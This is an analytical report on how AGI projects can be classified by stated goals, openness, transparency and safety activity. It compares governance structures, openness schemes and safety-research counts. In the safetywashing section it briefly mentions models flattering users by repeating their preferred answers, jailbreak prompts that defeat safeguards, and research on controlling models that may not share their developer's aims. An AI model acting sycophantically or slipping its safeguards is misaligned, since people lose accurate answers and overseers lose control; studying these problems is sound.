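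OpenAI now has a nonprofit foundation that controls a public benefit corporation with the same mission. OpenAI has said that the corporation's charter will require this mission to guide safety decisions. The foundation also holds a stake in the corporation that OpenAI expected to be worth more than $100 billion. Because the foundation's resources grow with the business, it would have a reason to want the business to make money even if it cared only about humanity. This makes it hard to code profit and humanitarian goals separately.

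*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who think Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, it could have been required to weigh other considerations.

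The duty's effect depends largely on who can enforce it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, while shareholders elect another three in a vote where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Someone classifying the project from the cover alone might overestimate the trust's independence.

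Stronger guardians could also cause problems. According to Fortune (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which people appointed to protect a company's mission harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Legal form is therefore better evidence of what a company is allowed to do than of its goals or what it will achieve.

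Securities filings offer another check, because US law allows investors to sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. This gives companies a reason to be careful about facts such as voting rights, revenue and known risks, but it does much less to make broad aspirations reliable. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding.

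A prospectus is also written for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, it played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A charity has the opposite incentive in its tax return, because the tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. If a company describes its purpose differently to investors and to the tax authority, a coder should record both descriptions.

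The business plan in a filing may be more informative than the mission. Mowshowitz identifies Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. This is relevant to anyone worried about a race, but classifying the company's goal as "humanitarian" or "profit" doesn't convey it. But filings cover few developers. Only six of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were in publicly traded companies, and those companies' filings describe the whole business, not just its AGI research.

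Spending and lobbying are harder to fake, but can be difficult to interpret. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company would buy computing power if it wanted profit or if it thought it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, so this spending is weak evidence of which goal is driving it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges are better evidence of a humanitarian goal because they would cost the people who made them a lot, but they remain statements until the money is paid.

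Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Coders could look for such cases in lobbying records. If a company says AGI should benefit everyone but opposes a safety law that would delay its products, that is some evidence that it cares more about profit than its mission suggests, though it may honestly believe the law is badly drafted. Coders would have to read its reasons and compare its positions on several bills, including some that would mainly burden its competitors.

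Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest also interviewing people involved in AGI research. Interviews might reveal disagreements within a project that do not appear on its website, though senior staff may just repeat the official mission.

### Why code the statements anyway

None of these alternatives could replace stated goals in a survey of the whole field. A one-person project on GitHub has no prospectus, lobbyist or board, but it may have a paragraph explaining its purpose. In 2020, the coders found enough in projects' own statements to assign at least one goal to 54 of the 72 projects. A comparison based on filings would leave out most of those 54.

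Statements are also easy to check, as the criticisms of the Curious AI and CommAI classifications show. If the coders had guessed at each founder's motives instead, readers would have had little to dispute except the coders' impressions.

People can also hold a company to what it has said. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have found that AI companies' conduct falls short of their rhetoric, a comparison that requires a record of what the companies said. Willison could trace OpenAI's retreat from its early promises because US charities' tax returns are public. Anthropic files no such returns, and its earlier wording is known because a researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, obtained its incorporation documents from the state of Delaware and shared them. For most projects the only record is a website, which the owner can rewrite at any time, so a survey that codes goals should keep a dated copy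 of every statement it uses.

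## Classifying projects by openness

Fitzgerald and colleagues measured openness by whether outsiders could get any of the source code for a project's AGI work. They coded a project "yes" if people could download some of that code, "restricted" if the project supplied it on request, and "no" if they found neither. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 33 were "yes", 5 were "restricted" and 34 were "no".

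Academic projects were much more likely than corporate ones to publish code. Eleven of the 15 academic projects did, compared with 14 of the 39 based in private corporations. This explains why the field looked less open in the second survey than in the first. Of Baum's 45 projects, 25 (56%) had open code. Adding the 25 projects he had missed, most of them run by companies, lowered the share for the same year to 46%, where it remained in 2020.

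Projects classified as "restricted" had quite different motives. Big Mother and the Brazilian project Drayker hoped to build a community of collaborators around their code, whereas Cyc used limited access to attract customers.

The bar for "yes" is low, since any AGI-related code is enough, even if it is only part of the system or an old version. OpenAI must have been among the 33, because it was one of only four projects in the survey with two types of institution, and the 33 included four such projects. Yet in 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, only through an online service and kept the model itself private.

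### What there is to open

The survey's question suits hand-written programs. Anyone with the source code of Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan, can run it, read it and change it. A trained model is different because the code that runs it does nothing useful without its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that its abilities depend on. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who study openness in generative AI, add that only a few large companies can afford the computing power to train such models, so even complete instructions for training one are of limited use to most people.

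A developer can release or withhold each of these separately:

- the weights
- the training data
- the training code, which prepares the data and trains the model
- the deployment code, which runs the finished model
- documentation of how the developer built and tested the model

The licence is a further choice, since it can allow any use or forbid some.

Openness can vary widely within a single project. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but disclosed very little else. The 2020 question can even lead to the wrong answer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model. But according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, the model's GitHub repository contains no code, so someone classifying the project from that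 repository alone would have to answer "no".

A single openness code for a whole company is also hard to defend. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's openness ranking of 123 model families places Meta's speech-recognition model Omnilingual ASR 16th and its Llama 3 117th. Openness is therefore easier to record for each release than for each project.

### How later schemes assign a category or score

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts a system on one of six levels, according to how outsiders can reach it:

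1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, where people use the system through the developer's own site
4. access through the cloud or an API, an interface that lets other software call the model
5. downloadable
6. fully open

The step from API to download matters a great deal for risk because a developer can cut off an API customer but can't recall a downloaded model. However, the gradient doesn't distinguish well-documented downloads from undocumented ones.

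The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three cumulative classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation under open licences. Class II, "Open Tooling", also requires the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data and a research paper. A model gets the highest class for which it has every required component, so a single missing component can lower its class.

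The Open Source AI Definition 1.0 is a pass-or-fail test published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long defined open source for ordinary software. To pass, a developer must release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, and must describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OSI does not require developers to release all the data, a concession to those who are allowed to use some data but not to redistribute it.

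The G7's digital ministers approved a four-tier typology in Paris on 29 May 2026. Their text is non-binding and covers only models with downloadable weights. The tiers differ as follows.

| Tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | released | all released | open source |
| Open Source AI | released | released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible | open source |
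| Open Weights AI | not required | not required | open source |
| Weights Available AI | not required | not required | restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

All four tiers require developers to release the weights and deployment code free of charge. If a developer of "Open Source AI" cannot share some data, it must describe that data in detail, including where it came from and how the developer filtered it. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the typology, says this tier broadly follows the OSI's own definition but allows fewer exceptions for withholding data. A developer that could share its data but preferred not to might therefore meet the OSI's definition without qualifying for the G7's second tier.

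In a 2024 study, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse took a more detailed approach, marking models as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of their work, defines each dimension by a question. Two of the questions are about weights, two about training data, and six about documentation, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a datasheet describing the training data. The other four cover training code, licences, packaging and API access. The index has since expanded to 15 dimensions.

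With so many dimensions, releasing only the weights does little to raise a model's openness rating. *How Open Are Open Models?*, a news article about the 2024 study, reports that Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct received no fully open marks. Falcon-40B-Instruct, another downloadable model, received two open marks and five partial ones.

Artificial Analysis turns openness into a number. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to three points on each of six components: access to the weights, the licence for the weights, access to the data, the licence for the data, technical disclosure, and the availability and licensing of training code. The company scores the data for pre-training, the main training stage, separately from the data for post-training, which refines the model afterwards, and averages the results. The final score is

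openness = 100 × points / 18.

OpenAI's o3 is among the lowest scorers, at 6, equivalent to one point out of 18. Under the rubric, a model gets that point if its weights are closed and its API limits which of its tokens (the units of text it produces) customers can see.

Any total openness score depends on how much each component counts. The European Open Source AI Index warns against a single standard because different fields need different things. Researchers who want to reproduce a result need the training code and data, while a company that wants to run the model on its own computers may care only about the weights and the licence.

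### Two models under five schemes

Apertus is a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The initiative's *Apertus* page describes the family as fully open, with training data, code, weights and methods all documented and reproducible. The current version, 1.5, was released in 2026. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is an open-weights model. The table classifies both, using the developers' releases where a scheme has no published result.

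| Scheme | Apertus | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | fully open | downloadable |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | pass | fail |
| G7 typology | Open Source AI with Open Data, if open licences cover all the data | Open Weights or Weights Available |
| European Open Source AI Index, August 2026 | 2nd of 123 (2025 version) | 82nd of 123 |
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | 89 (2025 version) | at most 56 |

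The schemes all rank Apertus as more open than Kimi K2.5, but they differ on the size of the gap. Kimi K2.5 is one level below Apertus on Solaiman's gradient, whereas it fails the OSI's test because Moonshot has not released the training code. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld place it 80 positions below Apertus, but that may not be a reliable measure of the gap, because their published list shows no scores and appears to put tied models in reverse alphabetical order.

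Kimi K2.5's score of 56 is the highest it could receive under the rubric. The model gets three points for its weights, at most two for its licence, at most one for describing its data, none for a data licence because Moonshot has not shared the data, at most three for technical disclosure and at most one for code. The total is at most 10 out of 18, or 56%. Apertus loses only two points, both because people who reuse its data must give attribution.

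The licence also makes Kimi K2.5 hard to place in the G7 typology. Moonshot modified the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, to require commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. If that counts as a restriction on use, the model is "Weights Available", but if it is only attribution, which many open-source licences require, "Open Weights" fits better. The G7 text defines an open-source licence as one that permits use "without restrictions", which favours "Weights Available", but it also refers to lists of recognised licences whose conditions include attribution.

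The indexes also differ in how finely they distinguish the most open models. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 14 models share the top score of 89, including Apertus, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and K2-V2 from Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models. The European index ranks these three 2nd, 4th and 13th. The group tied at the top may soon grow, since The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi institute has released six more models.

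A model's category can change within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 with API access only and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis accordingly labelled it proprietary on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. By early December, comparisons listed it as open-weights. Every openness classification therefore needs a date, and a promise to release weights should not count as a release.

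### Openwashing

Openwashing means claiming more openness than a release provides. The European Open Source AI Index gives the example of a developer that licenses one part of a system as open source and then calls the whole system open. This can have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act treats open-source systems differently. The index's researchers worried that an unclear definition would let companies claim exemptions the law did not intend for them.

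Dingemanse and Liesenfeld accuse Meta of marketing Llama as open source when very little apart from the weights was open. They trace this kind of mislabelling back to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT still ranks 31st of 123 in their index, well above most recent models, so a release can be relatively open and not deserve the label its developer gave it.

When the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 without its training data, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of conflating "open-weight" and "open-source". That complaint is sound, but Liesenfeld goes too far in also arguing that real evaluation is impossible without documented data. Outsiders can test a downloaded model on new tasks, though they can't easily rule out that it saw the answers to an older test during training.

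Exaggerated claims of openness seem common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI's definition of open source AI requires. The ten criteria printed beside that result are the OSI's older rules for software, which don't mention training data, so the finding makes sense only under the newer definition for AI.

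Withholding data is not openwashing if the developer is clear about it. Artificial Analysis lists competition, safety and legal compliance among the reasons for withholding something, and doesn't assume that more openness is always better. The G7 text says that anyone who calls an AI "open" should at least state which components are available and on what terms. Coders could follow the same rule by recording the components in one column and the developer's label in another. A mismatch between the columns would then identify openwashing without anyone having to guess the company's intentions.

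### Transparency is a separate attribute

Openness is how much of a project's work outsiders can obtain and use. It differs from transparency, which is how much they can find out about the project. A company could publish its energy use, safety tests and data workers' pay without releasing any model weights, or release the weights without publishing any of that information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure with 100 indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Releasing the weights satisfies one of them.

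The researchers asked each of the 13 companies they scored for a report on its practices, and seven supplied one. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team gathered the evidence itself. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked every item the agents found. The team then scored the companies and discussed the results with them, in a process that took a year.

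The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Based on the published figures, the five developers whose flagship models had open weights averaged about 50, and the eight closed developers averaged about 35. IBM accounts for most of the open developers' apparent advantage, since their average drops to about 39 without it. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, scored in the low seventies, more than twice the average of those last three.

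The European index ranks IBM's Granite 71st and DeepSeek V3.2 74th, almost level, although IBM's transparency score is far higher than DeepSeek's. The two assessments may cover different versions of the models, but the gap is probably mainly because they measure different things. Someone who used transparency as a stand-in for openness, or the reverse, would misjudge both companies.

A company's effort also affects its score. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and the team had to gather evidence by hand for all three of the lowest scorers. A low score could mean that a company keeps secrets, but it could also partly reflect that the company scattered its disclosures across many documents and didn't help anyone find them.

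### Why the transparency trend is hard to read

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method both times, so these shifts don't necessarily mean that companies became more open and then less open.

In 2023, the researchers scored only information that was already public. In 2024, they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of that year's improvement therefore came from asking companies for reports. In 2025, they replaced or rewrote many indicators and went back to finding the evidence themselves for nearly half the companies. The group of companies also changed.

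New indicators can lower scores even if no company changes its behaviour. One indicator, added in the 2025 edition, gives developers a point for measuring and disclosing the overlap between their training data and the tests they use to report a model's abilities. No company did so adequately, so none earned the point. The team also merged several older indicators on risks and limitations, so a company that had earned separate points for them could now earn fewer for the same disclosures.

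Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's fall of 29 points and Mistral's of 37 are harder to interpret because the indicators changed, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new indicators and fell by only two to six points.

The best remedy would be to rescore the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 indicators, much as Fitzgerald's team recoded the 2017 projects. An easier one would be to compare companies only on the indicators that stayed the same.

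### Does openness make AGI more dangerous?

Fitzgerald and colleagues saw the 33 projects with open code as a challenge for policy, because open code lets anyone, anywhere, work on AGI. But they did not settle whether publishing code does more harm than good, a question on which Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel disagree.

Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that openness could reduce the leading project's margin for caution. A project that is well ahead can delay its AGI for extra safety work without losing its lead. If it publishes its code and scientific results, its rivals catch up, and the same delay might let them overtake it. Openness could therefore make it impossible to win the race with any safety method that slows development. But Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial, and that the short-term effects of openness in general were mostly good.

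Goertzel worries more about who would control a closed AGI. He argues that large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their favour, and that open-source development would be a better alternative. He has a stake in this, since he leads two open projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET. His concern applies even to careful companies, because a corporation could build a perfectly reliable AGI and use it to entrench its power.

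The two arguments are about different dangers, so both could be right. Choosing between them requires judging whether an accident caused by haste or a concentration of power is more likely, and how much secrecy would slow competitors down. Experts whom Baum and colleagues consulted in 2011 disagreed about the merits of open-source development. The projects in the 2020 survey were divided too. MARAGI, SingularityNET and DeepBrainz wanted to make AGI research available to everyone, while the Human Brain Project feared that militaries would misuse open code.

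Which component is open also matters. Rivals in a race would learn most from training code and methods, because these help them build the next model. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only the weights of a capable model and the ability to run it and remove its safeguards. An overall openness score combines these components. Olmo 3 7B, a small model, scores 89 on the Artificial Analysis index, far above the highest score the much more powerful Kimi K2.5 could get. Yet Kimi K2.5 would probably be more useful to an attacker.

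In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which asks how much risk a release adds to what already exists. They call this its marginal risk. An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as phishing, and establishes how dangerous it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks whether defenders could adapt. If criminals can already write convincing phishing messages with other tools, an open model's ability to write them is weak evidence against releasing it.

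This approach improves on listing everything a model could do, but the result depends on the baseline. If analysts compare each new release only with the previous open model, every step may look small while the total risk grows. Closed models are also an imperfect baseline, because their developers can monitor users and block some of them. A baseline fixed at an earlier date would at least show the accumulated change. The approach also suits misuse better than Bostrom's race, where the harm comes from how competitors react and may not be traceable to any single release.

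### How far behind open-weights models are

Both disputes depend partly on how soon the public can download models as capable as closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weights models take to reach scores that proprietary models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

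Other estimates are slightly longer. In September, Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Epoch AI's figure was four months. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

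Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but this forecast is shaky because it depends on the difference between two fitted growth rates.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Once the best closed models are close to full marks on an old test, an open model can appear to catch up simply because the leaders' scores have little room left to rise.

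A lag of three to six months gives defenders some time to prepare before a new capability becomes impossible to recall. It leaves a leading developer little time for the delay Bostrom had in mind, at least if its closest competitor releases weights. But the short lag doesn't show that openness caused the close race, since Moonshot caught up while keeping its own training code private. These comparisons cover only released models, so the real gap is wider if closed laboratories are holding back stronger ones.

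## Classifying projects by safety activity

A project can publish all of its code, or none, and take no precautions either way, so the surveys code safety activity separately. In the 2020 survey, every project has exactly one of four codes:

- active: the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety issues.
- moderate: it acknowledges such issues but has no dedicated efforts.
- dismissive: it argues that concerns about AGI safety are wrong or misguided.
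- unspecified: public sources did not allow a judgment.

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded 18 of the 72 projects as active, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive, which leaves 38 unspecified. The table compares these figures with the two sets of results for 2017.

| Safety code | Baum's 45 projects, 2017 | All 70 known projects, 2017 | 72 projects, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 (29%) | 16 (23%) | 18 (25%) |
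| Moderate | 4 (9%) | 11 (16%) | 12 (17%) |
| Dismissive | 2 (4%) | 4 (6%) | 4 (6%) |
| Unspecified | 26 (58%) | 39 (56%) | 38 (53%) |

The survey points out that active and moderate projects together make up a larger share than in Baum's list, 42% against 38%. The whole increase is in moderate projects. The share of active projects is lower, because only three of the 25 projects Baum missed were doing safety work.

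GCRI has summarised these results in different ways. The survey says that most projects are not active on safety and that a "clear majority" had no identifiable engagement, though "clear majority" is a strong term for 53%. In a shorter summary on GCRI's website, Baum writes that "many projects are active on safety". The count of active projects, 18 out of 72, fits both "many" and "not most", so the counts are more informative than these descriptions.

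### What it takes to count as active

Some projects work on safety but also argue that the usual worries about AGI are misguided. Fitzgerald and colleagues code these as active. They code a project as moderate if it only acknowledges some dangers while rejecting others. They reason that a team may take certain dangers seriously without accepting the ones other people have raised. Without this rule, a team could lose credit for its safety work because it disagreed with Nick Bostrom about the dangers.

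The rule makes the dismissive code very narrow, since any safety work or acknowledgement of danger overrides it. The British company Susaro is among the 30 projects coded active or moderate, although the survey also describes the company as dismissing AGI risks as implausible if developers build AGI correctly. Four is therefore the minimum number of projects that reject common concerns.

A project needs little safety work to count as "active". AERA, a project at Reykjavik University, qualified with one cited paper from 2016 about keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself. The paper argues that certain design principles would make safety easy to achieve. A sceptical coder might consider that mildly dismissive, but AERA would still count as active under the tie-breaking rule.

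The paper's age is a bigger problem. AERA had to show some activity between 2018 and 2020 to be included in the survey, but the codebook sets no such limit for evidence of safety work. AGi3, a small American company, is also coded on old evidence. It is rated "moderate" because its founder, Peter Voss, mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. AGI Laboratory, another small American company, is rated "active" because its web page about ethics discusses AGI safety at length. DeepMind and OpenAI were running joint safety research in 2020, and the highest code available for that was also "active".

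In other cases the coders were strict. They left AIBrain unspecified because its chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had not done his AI safety work for the company. Each code rests on so little evidence that one missed document can change it. For example, the coders corrected the code for Leabra, a cognitive architecture from the University of Colorado, from unspecified to moderate because Baum had overlooked a 2017 paper.

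### Counting staff, computing power and frameworks

Outsiders can try to count the resources a developer devotes to safety, such as staff or a share of its computing power and budget, or the safety work it produces, such as published papers. These counts could distinguish AERA from DeepMind. Outsiders can also check whether a developer has a safety framework, a document that says which dangers the developer will test for and how it will respond to them.

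Staff numbers are mostly estimates. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. For the non-technical organisations, the author guessed the fraction of each one's staff that worked on safety. When a reader asked why the analysis counted Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, the author agreed to add more leading companies to the non-technical list. Even a company's own figure would depend on judgment, because an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could belong to a safety team or a product team.

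Any figure for the share of computing power a project devotes to safety should specify the total being measured. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, safety's share of its total computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more. Budget shares also need a specified total, as well as a rule for whose salaries count as safety spending.

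Whether a company has published a safety framework is much easier to verify. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by mid-2024, so this doesn't distinguish between them. Judging whether a framework is strict, or whether a company has weakened a promise to pause, takes expert graders like the seven on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

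### Counting papers

Anyone can count published papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and ran an automated search for safety terms in preprint titles. They attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. They then assigned each paper to the best fit among 11 research areas, based on earlier research agendas and conversations with experts, and checked their choices with a language model.

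Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about improving human feedback, meaning better ways to train models on people's judgments. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. Ten dealt with robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and nine with tests for dangerous properties. The remaining 11 were spread across five other areas. None of the 80 covered the risks from AI systems interacting with one another, or methods for controlling a model that may not share its developer's aims.

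Totals this small are sensitive to mistakes. An earlier version of the study left out relevant papers because of a software error. The corrected version still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another, with 12 of the 17 attributed to Anthropic.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched much more widely, starting with 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly from OpenAlex, an open database of research. About half contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "testing" and "evaluation". The researchers then used a language model to reject about two-thirds of those and sort the remaining 1,178 into eight categories. They also divided the credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

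| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | the same three, Meta, Microsoft and six US universities |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| What counts | technical work against large-scale misuse or accidents | work on safety or reliability, before or after release, including bias, privacy and policy |
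| Who decided | people, with a language model as a check | keywords, then a language model |
| Papers from companies | 80 | 383, or 255 after dividing credit |

In Strauss and colleagues' figures, after credit is divided, about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers are in the safety and reliability group, compared with an eighth of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and testing, while research on bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms of released systems, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

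The ranking of companies depends on whether one counts papers or citations. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any other institution in the study. OpenAI and Anthropic published far fewer, with 64 and 62 generative AI papers in total, but other researchers cited their safety work much more than any university's. Citation totals can also be badly wrong. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They recorded 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's papers, so the omission may have left out more than 40% of the true total.

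The more recent *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the whole field by topic. It drew on every alignment preprint the reviewers could find, a year of Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. Its website lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities, 13 on testing their autonomy and six on testing whether they could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and call themselves non-specialists in almost all of it. Their lists can show which topics are active, but classifying developers would require sorting the papers again by their authors' employers.

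### What counts as safety work

Delaney's study and Strauss's differ on whether a paper on racial bias in hiring software is safety research. The 2020 survey has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because its four codes record how much a project engages with safety but not which dangers it addresses. Among the companies the survey added, Brain Simulator II and DeepBrainz discuss the long-term dangers of AGI, whereas Cerenaut Research addresses only near-term problems such as job losses, racial profiling and misinformation.

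How much the definition matters is clear from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which sorts 6,442 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Each paper gets a score:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches).

A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Papers that match only safety keywords score 1, and those that match only ethics keywords score 0. A single keyword from the other set makes a paper mixed, yet only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, while 44.6% were purely safety and 45.9% purely ethics. A definition of safety activity that excludes ethics would therefore drop nearly half of this literature, and a company that mostly studied bias would look inactive.

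Another approach starts with people and institutions known for safety work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds papers from 35 selected laboratories and some individual authors to an existing collection. This approach finds relevant papers that use none of the expected keywords. But it favours developers that already have a reputation for safety, which is a problem if the purpose is to find out who does safety work.

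A codebook could avoid much of the dispute by recording which dangers a project works on instead of whether the work is labeled "safety". *Whose Safety?* (2026) does something like this for 69,290 conference papers, checking whether the abstracts mention harm to people and whether they describe it in the vocabulary of safety or ethics. For AGI projects, separate columns for misuse, loss of control, bias and unreliability would let readers apply their own definition of safety. Most cells would be empty for a one-person project, but large developers would be easier to compare.

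### Safetywashing

Work that mainly makes models more capable can also count as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title term to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They tested how easily this could happen by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is

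capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ,

where B is the table of scaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

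| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
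| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks did with one another (67.5% on average). A company could raise its scores on both just by training a larger model.

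The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It is useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

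Research using the correlated benchmarks may still be useful. Ren and colleagues' correlations compare different models, and a technique might still improve safety when a developer applies it to one model and changes nothing else. They reply that researchers often stop holding everything else fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research goes further than their evidence, because they tested benchmarks, not the theory's predictions about more advanced systems. The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and may not hold for current ones.

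Later evidence suggests a way to tell the two kinds of work apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy. Accepting such a loss is fairly good evidence that a company wanted the safety. But Stanford HAI also finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, so outsiders often can't tell what a company gave up.

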